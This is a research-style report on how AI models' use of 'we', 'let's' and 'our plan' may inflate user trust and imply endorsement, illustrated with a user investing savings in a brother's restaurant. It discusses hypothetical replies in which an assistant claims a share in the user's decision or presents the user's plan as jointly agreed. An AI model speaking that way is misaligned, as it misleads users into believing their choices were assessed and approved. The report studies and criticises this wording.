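# "We" and "let's" in AI assistants' replies and their effect on user trust

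## What "we" can mean in an assistant's reply

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write as partners of the person using them. They say "let's fix this" about a bug, refer to "our plan" and announce that "we're nearly there". In this report, "alliance language" means wording that presents the user and assistant as partners with a shared goal, task or bond. It may simply make a reply friendlier. It may also lead people to think that the assistant agrees with them, or endorses a decision it has never assessed, so that their trust no longer matches what the assistant deserves.

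Many languages have one pronoun for "you and I" and another for "I and some others, but not you". Linguists call these inclusive and exclusive "we". Domingo de Santo Tomás described the contrast in the languages of Peru in 1560. English uses "we" for both, and for several other things, so readers have to work out from context what an assistant's "we" means.

Suppose a user writes: "I'm putting my savings into my brother's restaurant. Help me write the email telling him yes." The user wants an email and has not asked whether the investment is wise. An assistant could use "we" in its reply in at least six ways.

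| Sense | Possible reply | Whom "we" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | "Let's draft it." | User and assistant, for the length of the task |
| Shared decision | "We're making a strong move." | User and assistant, as joint owners of the decision |
| Record of the conversation | "As we discussed, he'll want a figure." | User and assistant, as the two sides of an exchange |
| Human "we" | "We all get nervous about money." | Human beings, with the assistant counted among them |
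| Company "we" | "We don't sell your data." | The company, with the assistant speaking for it |
| "We" that means "you" | "How are we feeling about this?" | The user alone |

"Let's draft it" is a proposal, so it is neither true nor false, but it can imply an accurate description of the work. The user supplies the sum and the reasons, the assistant supplies sentences, and the user edits and sends them. That is joint work in the ordinary sense, and it involves no claim about the restaurant's prospects. The "we" of worked arithmetic, as in "if we take off the rent, we get $2,000 a month", is similar and about as harmless. But writing the email is part of the decision, because the user is saying yes in it, and an assistant that helps write it without raising a doubt could seem to approve.

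"We're making a strong move" makes two claims. The first is that the move is good, which "you're making a strong move" would also convey. The second is that the assistant shares in the decision, which is false because the assistant has no savings in the restaurant and loses nothing if it closes. The two sentences form a minimal pair, differing only in the feature under test, so an experiment that compared them would separate the effect of the shared ownership from the effect of the praise. The claim of ownership can also occur without praise, as in "our decision to invest". An assistant with access to the user's email and bank account could truthfully report that "we've sent the message and moved the money", because it carried out part of both acts, though the money at risk would still be the user's.

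The user can check whether "as we discussed" is true by scrolling up. In the restaurant case it would be false, since the user has only just opened the conversation, unless the assistant has a memory of earlier ones. Replacing "discussed" with "agreed", as in "As we agreed, the restaurant is a sound bet", presents a remark that one side made as a conclusion that both reached.

When an assistant uses "we" to mean humans, it falsely includes itself, even if the word is meant kindly. "Most people get nervous about money" would be just as reassuring, and true. In The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, an essayist asked ChatGPT why chatbots say "I". The answer began by explaining why "we allow" them to, and the essayist resented the pronoun, asking why ChatGPT should be "teamed up with us". *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social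 behavior in chatbots, likewise counts it as a violation when a model groups itself with people, for example by writing "our emotions" or "as people, we tend to". It exempts "let's figure this out" as "normal task-oriented language", and also exempts "as we discussed".

That rule would also allow "We're making a strong move", because it doesn't imply that the assistant is human. A separate rule in Huang and colleagues' rubric, against deferring to users' questionable beliefs or decisions, might prohibit it. But that separate rule concerns agreement and would apply equally to "you're making a strong move". A low rate of pronoun violations on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a model claims a share in users' decisions.

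Company "we" is exclusive, and it can be literally true if the company has the policy that the assistant reports. Some firms ask for it. The services marketplace Thumbtack, in its Thumbprint design guidelines, tells writers of chatbot text to default to "we" over "I". *Chatbots language design* (2021), a study that predates today's assistants, suggests that "we" may lend a chatbot credibility by placing it in a community of knowledgeable people, and reports that participants preferred the plural. However, the analysis treated "I" and "we" as a single linguistic feature, so the evidence for that preference is weaker than it would be from comparing replies that differ only in the pronoun. The study also concerns a chatbot that seems to have colleagues behind it, not one that sides with the user.

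Hospital staff sometimes say "we" when they mean "you". García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, a review of how people talk to older adults, calls this collective framing and gives the example of a nurse who says "here comes our pill" when only the patient will swallow it. In *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023), 31 older adults rated 41 clips of nursing staff caring for hospital patients with dementia. On five-point scales, neutral clips averaged 1.7 for patronizing and 4.0 for respectful. Averages for the features of elderspeak ranged from 2.1 to 2.9 for patronizing and from 2.8 to 3.8 for respectful. Collective "we" was one of ten features, out of eleven, rated significantly more patronizing and less respectful than neutral speech.

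It is unclear how much of this applies to typed replies from software. The listeners judged human voices in a setting where the patient depends on the nurse. García attributes the patronizing effect to combinations of cues in which exaggerated intonation plays a large part, and text has no intonation. This "we" can also soften a doubt, as in "Are we sure we can afford to lose this?", which is a question about the user's money and hardly sounds like approval.

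Studies that count words usually count several of these senses together. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, Ryu, Heisig and colleagues (2023) analyzed 28 psychotherapy transcripts and put "we", "our", "us" and "let's" into one category. They acknowledge that they did not examine the context of each use. With the same method, "let's draft it" and "we're making a strong move" would each add one to the total.

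A count of pronouns would also miss much alliance language, such as "I'm on your side" and "you and I make a good team", neither of which contains "we". Huang and colleagues include "I'm always here for you" and "I trust your judgment" among their warning signs. The user with the restaurant could hear the first as an offer of support whatever happens, while the second comes close to telling the user to go ahead.

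### The working alliance

The most developed account of partnership in conversation comes from psychotherapy. Therapists call the collaborative relationship between therapist and client a working alliance, and research has linked it to treatment outcomes. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) divides it into three parts: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of bonds.

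Goals are what the two people are trying to change. A psychoanalyst and a patient have to agree that the patient's troubles come partly from the patient's own thoughts and actions, and Bordin points out that someone short of food has no reason to accept such a goal. Behavior therapists tend to choose narrower goals, such as changing a specific act in specific situations. Tasks are what each person does to reach the goals. The analyst's patient says whatever comes to mind, while the behavior therapist's patient may keep a daily record of assertive and submissive acts. Bordin was convinced that a task works only as well as the therapist can connect it to the patient's own sense of the difficulty.

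Bonds are the feelings of trust and attachment that the work requires, and they differ in kind as well as in strength. A therapist who hands a patient a form to fill in creates a different kind of bond from one who shares their own feelings. Bordin also distinguishes a therapist who acts as a caretaker, taking charge for a time, from one who acts as a consultant and leaves responsibility with the patient. In the restaurant example, an assistant that says "Here's a draft; the decision is yours" is acting as a consultant, while one that says "leave it to me, we'll get this done" is closer to a caretaker.

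Bordin thought the idea would extend beyond therapy to other relationships in which one person seeks change and another helps bring it about, such as student and teacher or a community group and its leader. A user who wants an email fits that description loosely at best, while one who wants help with a drinking problem fits it much better. *When Etiquette Really Matters* (Bickmore, 2002) applied the three parts to software in a case of the second kind, a program that encouraged students to exercise. Bickmore proposed building an alliance through small talk, empathy for the user's emotional state, and goals and tasks that the program makes explicit and reviews regularly, but did not list pronouns as a way to build one.

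Bordin saw agreement as something two people reach after openly discussing their differing hopes and expectations. An assistant that writes "our plan" in its first reply has skipped that process and is presenting the user's own plan as a shared one.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), a questionnaire that clients, therapists or observers fill in. The original has 36 statements, twelve for each of Bordin's parts. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (never) to 7 (always), so totals range from 36 to 252, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital. Short forms have twelve statements. *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process*, a study of crisis-line volunteers, gives an example of each kind of statement from the therapist's version: the volunteer and caller are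 working towards agreed aims (goal), they agree on the steps that would improve the caller's situation (task), and they respect each other (bond).

If the user with the restaurant filled in such a form about the assistant, the goal statement would be hard to answer, because the goal could be a good email, which user and assistant agree on, or a safe and worthwhile use of the savings, which they have never discussed. A high score could reflect either reading.

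Endorsement is a limited part of the alliance. In a strong alliance, according to Horvath and Marx, counselor and client are "mutually endorsing and valuing the goals" of the work. The bond does not require endorsement. One of the twelve statements in the client's short form, which WorldVistA's *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)* reproduces, is that the client feels the therapist cares even when the client does things the therapist disapproves of. None of the twelve is about whether the therapist thinks a particular decision is a good one. So a study that finds high alliance scores for a chatbot has not shown that users believe the chatbot approves of their choices.

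In *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties*, Paap, Karel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 66 studies and counted 44 versions of the inventory. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that its statements capture the alliance, mainly because developers had seldom consulted patients or practitioners. Evidence for the three-part structure was also conflicting, as the answers on goals and tasks merged into one factor in some samples. A difference between goal and task scores in a chatbot study may therefore not be meaningful.

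### Trust, reliance and perceived endorsement

Trust is the user's belief that the assistant is reliable and means well. Researchers mostly measure it by asking users what they believe. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 participants configured a chatbot's personality. On average, they rated their trust in AI generally at 3.57 before the session and their trust in that chatbot at 3.85 afterwards.

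Reliance is how people act on what the assistant tells them, whether they accept it, check it, or reject it. A user who sends the assistant's draft to their brother unread is relying on the assistant, and so is a user who copies its estimate of a restaurant's profits into a loan application. Reliance can differ from trust, since someone in a hurry may send a draft from an assistant they distrust.

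Calibration is how closely users' trust in an assistant, or their reliance on it, matches how often it is right. If an assistant answers ten questions about a restaurant's finances and gets seven right, a user who accepts all ten relies on it too much. A user who accepts seven looks well calibrated, but those seven could include all three wrong answers, so a good test has to compare acceptance with accuracy answer by answer. Calibration also varies by subject, since the same assistant may deserve nearly full confidence on the tone of an email and much less on whether a new restaurant will survive.

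Perceived endorsement is the user's belief that the assistant agrees with a claim or approves of a decision. A user can trust the assistant without perceiving endorsement, or the reverse. If the assistant writes a good email but adds that putting all one's savings into a single restaurant is a serious risk, the user may think it honest and competent while knowing that it does not endorse the plan. If it instead replies "We're making a strong move!", the user may take this as approval but think that the assistant would encourage anyone. Approval that the user does not trust may have little influence on what they do.

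Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing the two. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot that reinforced people's opinions with one that opposed them and one that stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Only the opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than the others, so taking the user's side was not necessary for trust, but arguing against the user reduced it. The experiment did not test the word "we", although one participant used it unprompted, recalling a chatbot's friendly attitude and adding that "we were able to reach a consensus".

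The risk is that a user with good reason to trust the assistant's drafting will take "let's draft it" as approval of the restaurant investment. The assistant has made no claim about the investment, so the user has no assessment to check and may send the money believing that a knowledgeable assistant has reviewed the plan.

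## How shared wording could be heard as agreement

A user who takes "let's draft it" as approval of the restaurant reads more into the phrase than it means. Linguistics, sociology, philosophy and social psychology each offer an account of how that could happen. All four accounts describe interaction between people, so applying them to an assistant is extrapolation. They also disagree about which sentences people would mistake for agreement.

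### Politeness

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, developed the theory that, according to *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), researchers use most when they study politeness between people and robots. It starts from "face", the self-image that people try to maintain in company. Negative face is the wish to act unimpeded. Positive face is the wish for approval, which *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* explains more exactly as wanting others to want for you what you want for yourself. Orders, requests and criticism threaten face, and Brown and Levinson express the size of the threat as a sum:

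W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their culture considers the act. The larger W is, the more the speaker needs to soften the act.

Inclusive "we" is one way to soften a demand. A hungry person says "Let's get on with dinner, eh?" to the person who will do the cooking. The speaker words the demand as something both will do, so the hearer takes it as a sign of cooperation and it feels less like an order. Because people expect this kind of talk from friends, a stranger can also exploit it to suggest that the two are closer than they are.

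In *When we means you*, Wilson analyzed talk in a New Zealand rugby team and argued that leaders soften directives and criticism by saying "we," as if including themselves, when they mean the players. The leaders were people with authority over a team they belonged to, so the argument applies only loosely to an AI assistant.

An assistant rarely asks for favors, so its replies threaten the user's face mostly when they give instructions or corrections. Politeness theory predicts that "we" will matter in those cases. "We've left out the rent" should offend the user less than "you've left out the rent" and make them more willing to fix the mistake. Researchers have tested a version of this prediction with polite tutoring software.

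The theory gives less support to the idea that "let's" conveys agreement. Brown and Levinson list including the hearer in an activity as a way to show cooperation, but they list seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement separately, as ways to claim common ground. A speaker can therefore use "let's" without agreeing with anything. For the user with the restaurant, the risk comes from the softening. The user could take "we might want to keep some savings back" as a detail of the plan, but would recognize "don't put in all your savings" as an objection. The user would then see the reply as a stronger endorsement because they missed the doubt it expressed.

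One weakness of this account is that many uses of "let's" have no imposition to soften. When a user has asked for an email, for example, "let's draft it" imposes nothing on them. It still suggests closeness, which someone who expected a tool may find presumptuous. Experiments have tested whether customers react in a similar way to companies' wording.

### Who stands behind the words

*Forms of Talk*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), divides the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the utterance. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but when a politician delivers a speech that an aide wrote, the aide is the author and the politician is the principal, who has to answer for it.

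Likewise, the assistant writes the restaurant email, but the user sends it, and only the user is committed to the "yes". People don't usually assume that a speechwriter shares every opinion in the speech, so a user who thinks of the assistant as a speechwriter has no reason to take a well-written draft as a sign that the assistant approves.

"We" can blur that division. Goffman observed that principals often speak as "we", as members of a group or holders of an office, and that a speaker who speaks in a particular capacity also partly assigns one to the listener. A user who reads "our decision to invest" may take the decision to be shared, conclude that the assistant has taken a position too, and start to see themselves as its partner.

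On this account, the rest of the sentence matters more than the pronoun. "We've decided to invest" should do much more than "let's draft it" to make users think the assistant endorses their choice, because it attributes a position to the assistant rather than just proposing an action. Goffman gives the example of two mechanics repairing a car. A recording of their talk might make little sense to someone who couldn't see the car, because the talk is part of the repair. If one of them says "let's try the other valve", neither has said whether the car is worth repairing.

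A reply can sound like an endorsement even without "we". Goffman noted that people commonly hear a bare statement, such as "The job will be done by three o'clock", as the speaker's own belief or intention. "Strong move!" already sounds like the assistant's opinion. Researchers who asked participants only whether the assistant approved might therefore find no difference between "we're making a strong move" and "you're making a strong move". They should also ask who would be responsible if the restaurant failed. In Macquarie University's *There's no 'I' in team*, Wilson says that the "we" of coaches and chief executives is about "collective responsibility for success and failure". The assistant would not share in the restaurant's failure the way a coach shares in a defeat.

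It is uncertain whether users treat software as a principal. Some may regard the assistant as an elaborate loudspeaker, or think that the company behind it is the one committed to its words. These users might ignore the "our" in "our decision" because they see no partner it could refer to. The question becomes more practical when an assistant can act as well as write. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's ideas from speech to all human action. By analogy, an assistant that transferred savings on a user's instruction would be the animator of the transfer and the user its principal, a difference that "we've moved the money" leaves out.

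### Joint commitment

Philosophers have asked what makes two people's actions a joint action. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can rightly demand that he explain himself or keep going, but a bystander cannot. Unless they had some special understanding, José also needs Marta's agreement to drop out without fault, so he cannot just announce that he is going home.

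Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. Two people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and both know that this has happened. Neither can then cancel it alone. They have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", meaning that their words and actions together should resemble those of a single endorser.

A speaker can use "we" to propose a joint commitment or to pretend that one exists. *We are no Plural Subject* (Jansen, 2018) describes Gilbert's terms for these two uses. In an initiatory use, such as "Shall we dance?", speakers signal that they are ready and wait for an answer. In a tendentious use, speakers talk as if there were a joint commitment when they know there is none. An assistant's "Let's draft it" is initiatory, while "our plan" is close to tendentious when it appears in the assistant's first reply to a plan the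 user made alone.

If the user answers "Yes, let's," they and the assistant have exchanged words that would commit two people. The user may then begin to expect what Marta expects of José, including some warning before things go wrong. If the assistant says nothing about the savings, the user could take its silence as a sign that it sees no problem. The user could therefore infer endorsement even if the assistant never praised the decision or commented on it. The idea of joint commitment also suggests that the user may hesitate to abandon "our plan" halfway and may feel let down if the assistant later argues against it.

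Even if the assistant said "our plan" sincerely, the user would learn little about what it thinks. In Gilbert's example, getting to the bank is Marta and José's collective goal even if Marta secretly intends to start a quarrel halfway there and José plans to complain about his knee. Similarly, Gilbert argues that "We believe that it is going to rain" need not be short for "we both believe" it. The theory therefore doesn't support concluding from "our plan" that the assistant thinks the plan is wise. Users may well conclude this anyway, since people who join a plan usually think it is a good one.

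The obligations may also be very weak. Gilbert describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together on the understanding that either can stop whenever they like. Using an assistant is probably more like this than like the walk to the bank. People close the window without asking permission, and there is little they could do to hold the assistant to a promise. Gilbert's rules for "we" also restrict it to animate beings. Jansen counters with "My umbrella and I, we never part", but adds that an umbrella can't signal readiness for joint action. An assistant can at least produce the words for that, so it is harder to rule out than an umbrella.

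Jansen's main objection is that "we" doesn't imply joint commitment. It refers to two or more people, including the speaker, and people can say "We have nothing in common" without suggesting closeness. Part of Gilbert's evidence is that "Shall we go for a walk?" can seem too intimate where "Would you like to go for a walk with me?" does not. Jansen replies with another of Gilbert's cases, in which an acquaintance has falsely claimed to be willing to play chess. Someone who knows the truth would find it awkward to ask "Shall we play chess?", but "Would you play chess with me?" would be just as awkward, so the pronoun can't be the cause.

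If Jansen is right, replacing "we" with "you and I" should change very little. Some uses may also be heard as mere convention. Jansen suggests that a doctor who asks "How are we today?" may be following a custom without thinking of a team, and users may likewise hear "let's" as a routine way to begin a task. This objection seems strong for "let's check the figures" but much weaker for "our decision", because people don't routinely claim a share of someone else's choice in the same way.

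### Shared group membership

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and tend to favor fellow members. The groups can be trivial. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues split Bristol schoolboys at random but told them the split reflected a taste for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and most boys favored their own group.

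The word "we" may contribute to this effect. In a 1990 study, Charles Perdue and colleagues showed people nonsense syllables paired with pronouns. Participants rated the syllables as more pleasant when they were paired with words like "we" and "us" than with words like "they" and "them". The pronouns appeared without a speaker or any advice, so the result is evidence of a pleasant association but provides little evidence about trust.

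If this reasoning applies to assistants, "we" would lead the user to place the assistant in their own group, whose members they expect to mean well. Turner also argued that people expect to agree with those they see as members of their own category, at least on matters relevant to it. The user would then give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and assume that it shares their view of the restaurant.

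This is the broadest of the four predictions. Trust should rise even for replies that contain no "we", and trust gained from a friendly email could extend to advice about investments. Repetition should strengthen the effect, and so should a common opponent. For example, if a bank has refused the brother a loan, the assistant might write "they don't understand what we're building", which puts the user and the assistant on the same side against the bank.

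But it is unclear what group a user and an assistant would both belong to. Many users will see the assistant as a machine, and claiming membership as an outsider can backfire, as it did with the essayist who resented being grouped with ChatGPT. An authority had also assigned the Bristol boys to a category, whereas an assistant's "let's" gives the user a shared task. People share tasks with many parties they don't identify with, such as a tax office.

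### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Wording that should matter most | Expected change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "We've left out the rent" | Takes the correction better, but may underestimate how serious it is |
| Goffman's roles | "Our decision to invest" | Thinks the assistant has taken a position and shares responsibility |
| Joint commitment | "Let's do this", once the user agrees | Expects warnings and feels less free to drop the plan |
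| Social identity | Repeated "we", especially against a "they" | Trusts the assistant more on every subject |

Experimenters could separate these accounts fairly easily. They could have an assistant use "we" while editing an email, then answer an unrelated medical question in neutral wording. Social identity theory predicts extra trust in the medical answer, while Goffman's roles give no reason to expect any. They could also have the assistant stay silent about an obvious risk. If the joint commitment account is right, users who had agreed to "let's do this" should be more likely than others to think the assistant had looked for risks and found none.

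Goffman's account seems the most useful for judging an individual sentence, because it separates helping with an action from sharing a position. It can't explain why "let's draft it" would mislead anyone. The most plausible explanation is that people expect a partner to speak up if they disagreed, but how many users expect this of software is an empirical question.

### When more trust helps and when it hurts

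If "we" does raise trust, its effect on users depends on how much they already trust the assistant. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, distinguish the trust people feel from the system's trustworthiness. They argue that conversational cues such as fluent language and apparent empathy produce trust that a chatbot hasn't earned. In their view, people often trust chatbots more, and sooner, than they trust factory automation, and that trust matches the system's reliability less well. Their position paper presents no new data and doesn't discuss "we". If they are right, many users already trust chatbots too much, and wording that adds trust will tend to hurt them, though it could help users who trust too little.

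In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 replies, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts some and rejects the rest. After rejecting a reply, the user looks elsewhere and finds the right answer half the time.

| User and wording | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Replies rejected | Right answers found elsewhere | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user, neutral | 76 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 84 |
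| Trusting user, "we" | 78 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 82 |
| Distrustful user, neutral | 50 | 2 | 48 | 24 | 74 |
| Distrustful user, "we" | 65 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 80 |

"We" leaves the trusting user with two fewer right answers. With neutral wording this user already accepts 76 of the 80 right replies, so most of the additional replies they accept are wrong. The distrustful user, with neutral wording, rejects 30 right replies and replaces them with searches that fail half the time. "We" leads this user to accept 15 more right replies and only 3 more wrong ones, for a net gain of six right answers.

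The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the user accepts R right and W wrong replies, and finds the right answer after a rejection with probability q, then:

right answers in total = R + q(100 − R − W)

If the new wording leads the user to accept *a* more right replies and *b* more wrong ones, the total changes by *a* − *q*(*a* + *b*). This is positive only when *a*/(*a* + *b*) is greater than *q*, meaning the newly accepted replies are right more often than the user would have been without them. For the trusting user, 2 of the 8 newly accepted replies are right, or 25%, which is below the 50% the user achieves alone. For the distrustful user, 15 of 18 are right, or 83%.

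So the outcome also depends on how often the user finds the right answer after rejecting the assistant's. If the trusting user did so only 20% of the time, "we" would raise the total slightly, from 79.2 to 79.6. If the distrustful user were an expert who did so 90% of the time, "we" would lower it from 93.2 to 92.

A trust questionnaire could show an increase for both users without showing the difference between them. Counting accepted errors would also be misleading, because they rise in both cases, from 8 to 14 and from 2 to 5. Researchers have to compare acceptance with accuracy for each reply and also record how users fared after rejecting one.

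The example also treats all errors as equally serious. If one of the trusting user's six extra errors was about the savings and the other five were about the tone of an email, counting the loss as two answers in a hundred would greatly understate it. And the example leaves out the case where the assistant never assessed the restaurant, because there is then no reply to count as right or wrong.

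## Transcript studies of therapists, couples and doctors

Recordings of human conversations offer a first check on whether "we" raises trust. Researchers have compared how often therapists, spouses and doctors say it with ratings of the relationship. Couples who say "we" more often usually have better relationships, but a small study of therapists found the opposite.

### How much the alliance matters in therapy

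Patients who report a good working alliance with their therapist tend to do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found an average correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation was nearly the same, at 0.275, for therapy by internet, email, video or phone, so it doesn't depend on being in the same room. These figures don't show whether people can form such an alliance with software.

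Researchers disagree about whether the alliance causes the improvement. A patient who already feels better may rate the therapist more warmly, which would make the alliance a by-product of recovery. The idea that the alliance causes improvement also fits poorly with the usual model of medicine. As *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* points out, an antibiotic kills most bacteria regardless of who provides it.

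Flückiger and colleagues tested the by-product explanation on 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for other factors, such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they improved early on. Adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, not a significant change, but researchers can adjust only for factors they measured. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) pooled data on individual patients and, according to a summary in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, found that alliance and symptoms influenced each other over the first seven sessions. An experiment would give more direct evidence, but Flückiger and colleagues consider it impossible because assigning patients to a bad alliance would be unethical.

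Even if the alliance helps patients, saying "we" may not. Flückiger and colleagues write that a listener can identify an empathic remark but can't pick out any single response as "the alliance". They illustrate this with a session in which a client calls the therapist the expert and asks for the best way to stop worrying. The therapist replies that "we need a common understanding" of the problem and of how to proceed. The client, a little annoyed, asks if the therapist is going to say what to do, and the two go on to discuss a thought diary that the client finds silly. The therapist uses "we" to seek an agreement that doesn't exist yet, whereas an assistant that says "our plan" early on presumes one.

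### Therapists' "we" and patients' ratings

Ryu and colleagues recorded their 28 sessions at two outpatient clinics in New York. Each session had a different patient, and 18 therapists took part. The typical pair was at about its fourteenth session. Afterwards the patient and therapist separately filled in a twelve-statement version of the WAI, scored from 12 to 84. Patients' totals averaged 70, so most were fairly satisfied. Software measured pronouns as a share of each speaker's words. "We" words made up 0.99% of therapists' speech and 0.52% of patients'.

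The more often therapists said "we", the lower patients rated the alliance (r = −0.45). The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 28 sessions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.71 to −0.09. Eight of the therapists appear in more than one session, so one therapist who often said "we" and received low ratings could have been counted several times.

The result came mainly from the 15 patients with personality disorders, among whom the correlation was −0.58. Twelve of them had borderline personality disorder, which often involves intense and unstable relationships. They may react to a therapist's "we" differently from how someone who wants help with an email reacts to an AI assistant's.

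The correlation also wasn't specific to "we". Therapists' use of "I" had the same correlation with patients' ratings (−0.45), and patients' own use of "I" had a similar one (−0.42). Ryu and colleagues note that the sentences containing these words mostly disclosed the speaker's thoughts and emotions. Patients may therefore have been reacting mainly to how much therapists talked about their own thinking, and little to any suggestion of partnership.

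Patients also played a trust game for money. In each of ten rounds, an investor sent the patient part of a 20-unit stake. The amount tripled, and the patient decided how much to send back. For example, an offer of 10 units became 30, and a patient who returned 15 had repaid half. Patients received a bonus in proportion to what they kept. The researchers told them to imagine that the investor was their therapist, but a computer made the offers.

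Patients whose therapists said "we" more often repaid a smaller share (r = −0.38). The correlation was stronger for "I" (r = −0.53). Ryu and colleagues treat repayment as a sign of how trustworthy the patient finds the therapist. That is debatable, because the investor takes the risk in this game and has to trust. The patient already has the money, so returning it shows something closer to fairness or gratitude. Repayment rose with patients' alliance ratings (r = 0.48), so it probably reflects how they felt about the therapist, but it doesn't show whether they would have relied on the therapist's advice.

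The researchers then tested whether repayment could account statistically for the link between therapists' pronouns and alliance ratings. It could for "I", but the result for "we" fell just short of significance. The confidence interval for "I" (−4.37 to −0.03) barely excluded zero and the one for "we" (−7.50 to 0.01) barely included it, so these results are poor evidence that the two pronouns work differently.

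Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that one might have expected "we" to go with a stronger alliance. They suggest that therapists may have used it as a technique to bring "the strained relationships the patients were dealing with" into a spirit of togetherness. Those relationships could be with other people or with the therapist, though one of the works they cite here is about repairing ruptures between therapist and patient. If therapists say "we" more when a patient is pulling away, the strain would explain both the more frequent "we" and the low rating. Saying "we" might even have kept the rating from being lower.

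It is also unclear which sense of "we" these patients heard, because the count pools every sense and includes "let's". Ryu and colleagues print two examples. In a session that the patient rated at 45, the therapist says "that's really important for our work now let's talk about that". In one rated at 75, the therapist describes what "we've been doing". Both uses are inclusive and refer to joint work, like "let's draft it", and the therapist doesn't claim a share in the patient's decisions in either. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that saying "we" more often would make an assistant seem more of a partner, but it has little bearing on "our decision to invest".

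*Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 431 counseling sessions in Chinese and 520 in English. It ranked features of the wording by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the alliance score. The most informative feature was all pronouns counted together, the client's in the Chinese sessions and the therapist's in the English ones. "We" was also counted separately, and it was not among the ten most informative features in either language. The word may matter little, or a single count may mix uses with opposite effects.

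The dialogues in this study came from books and blogs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the alliance in nearly all of them on eleven points, such as the clarity of the goals and the therapist's empathy. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with those of trained psychology students, about as closely as human raters agreed with each other. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to how cooperative a conversation looks to a reader, but no client rated the alliance, so they may differ from what the client felt.

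Some of the rankings may also reflect how much people talked. Many of the top features are totals for a whole session, so they grow with its length, and a talkative client would tend to use more pronouns and also score higher for participation and self-disclosure. In the Chinese sessions, the predicted alliance was higher when the client said "I" more, whereas Ryu and colleagues found the reverse among their patients. No pronoun seems likely to have the same relationship to the alliance across such different settings.

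### Why couples are different

*Communal Coping in Couples With Health Problems* (Rentscher, 2019) reviewed research on partners who treat one person's illness as "our problem". In one study, researchers interviewed 60 couples in which one partner had heart failure. Couples who said "we" more, relative to "I", had better relationships. The healthy spouse's use of "we" also predicted improvement in the patient's symptoms over the next six months. Another analysis combined four trials with 188 couples in which one partner had an alcohol use disorder. The more the spouse said "we" in the first therapy session, the larger the share of days the patient abstained from alcohol six months after treatment.

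Couples who say "you" more often tend to have worse conversations. *Examining the Effects of Couples' Real-Time Stress and Coping Processes* suggests that the word can signal distance or blame, as in "You never do the dishes". "We" may therefore appear to help partly because it doesn't accuse the partner, which would fit politeness theory.

But a couple's "we" refers to a life they share outside the conversation. Partners share a home and often money and children, and one partner's illness changes the other's life. If the restaurant investor's spouse said "we're putting in our savings", that could be literally true, and the spouse would lose money if the restaurant failed. A therapist shares only the work of therapy with a patient, and an assistant shares even less with a user.

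Either partner can also dispute or confirm the other's "we". *Associations between Relational Pronoun Usage and the Quality of Early Family Interactions* opens with a mother saying that "we" try to teach their son values. The father adds "Our values", and she agrees, so each has confirmed the other's "we". When an assistant writes "our plan", the user usually reads on without confirming it.

The exception in Rentscher's review may be more relevant to assistants than the general finding. One study found that when the spouse used more "we" relative to "I" than the patient did, the couple tended to fall into a pattern in which one partner makes demands and the other withdraws. Perhaps the spouse was claiming a closeness that the patient didn't feel. An assistant that keeps writing "our restaurant" to a user who writes "my brother's restaurant" is similarly one-sided, although the user can leave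 more easily than the patient can.

Researchers can separate some uses of "we" by reading the transcripts. For *A Pronoun Analysis of Couples' Support Transactions* (2016), Hinnekens, Lemmens and colleagues recorded 48 Flemish couples discussing personal problems. Two coders read each pronoun in context and discarded those in fillers, false starts, general remarks and quotations. The remaining "we" words made up slightly under 1% of what the partners said. That is close to the rate for Ryu and colleagues' therapists, though these couples had lived together for 17 years on average. The comparison is loose because the languages and counting methods differ, but it suggests that frequency alone can't distinguish couples who live together from therapists and their clients. With a few more categories, coders could also distinguish "let's talk about that" from "our decision".

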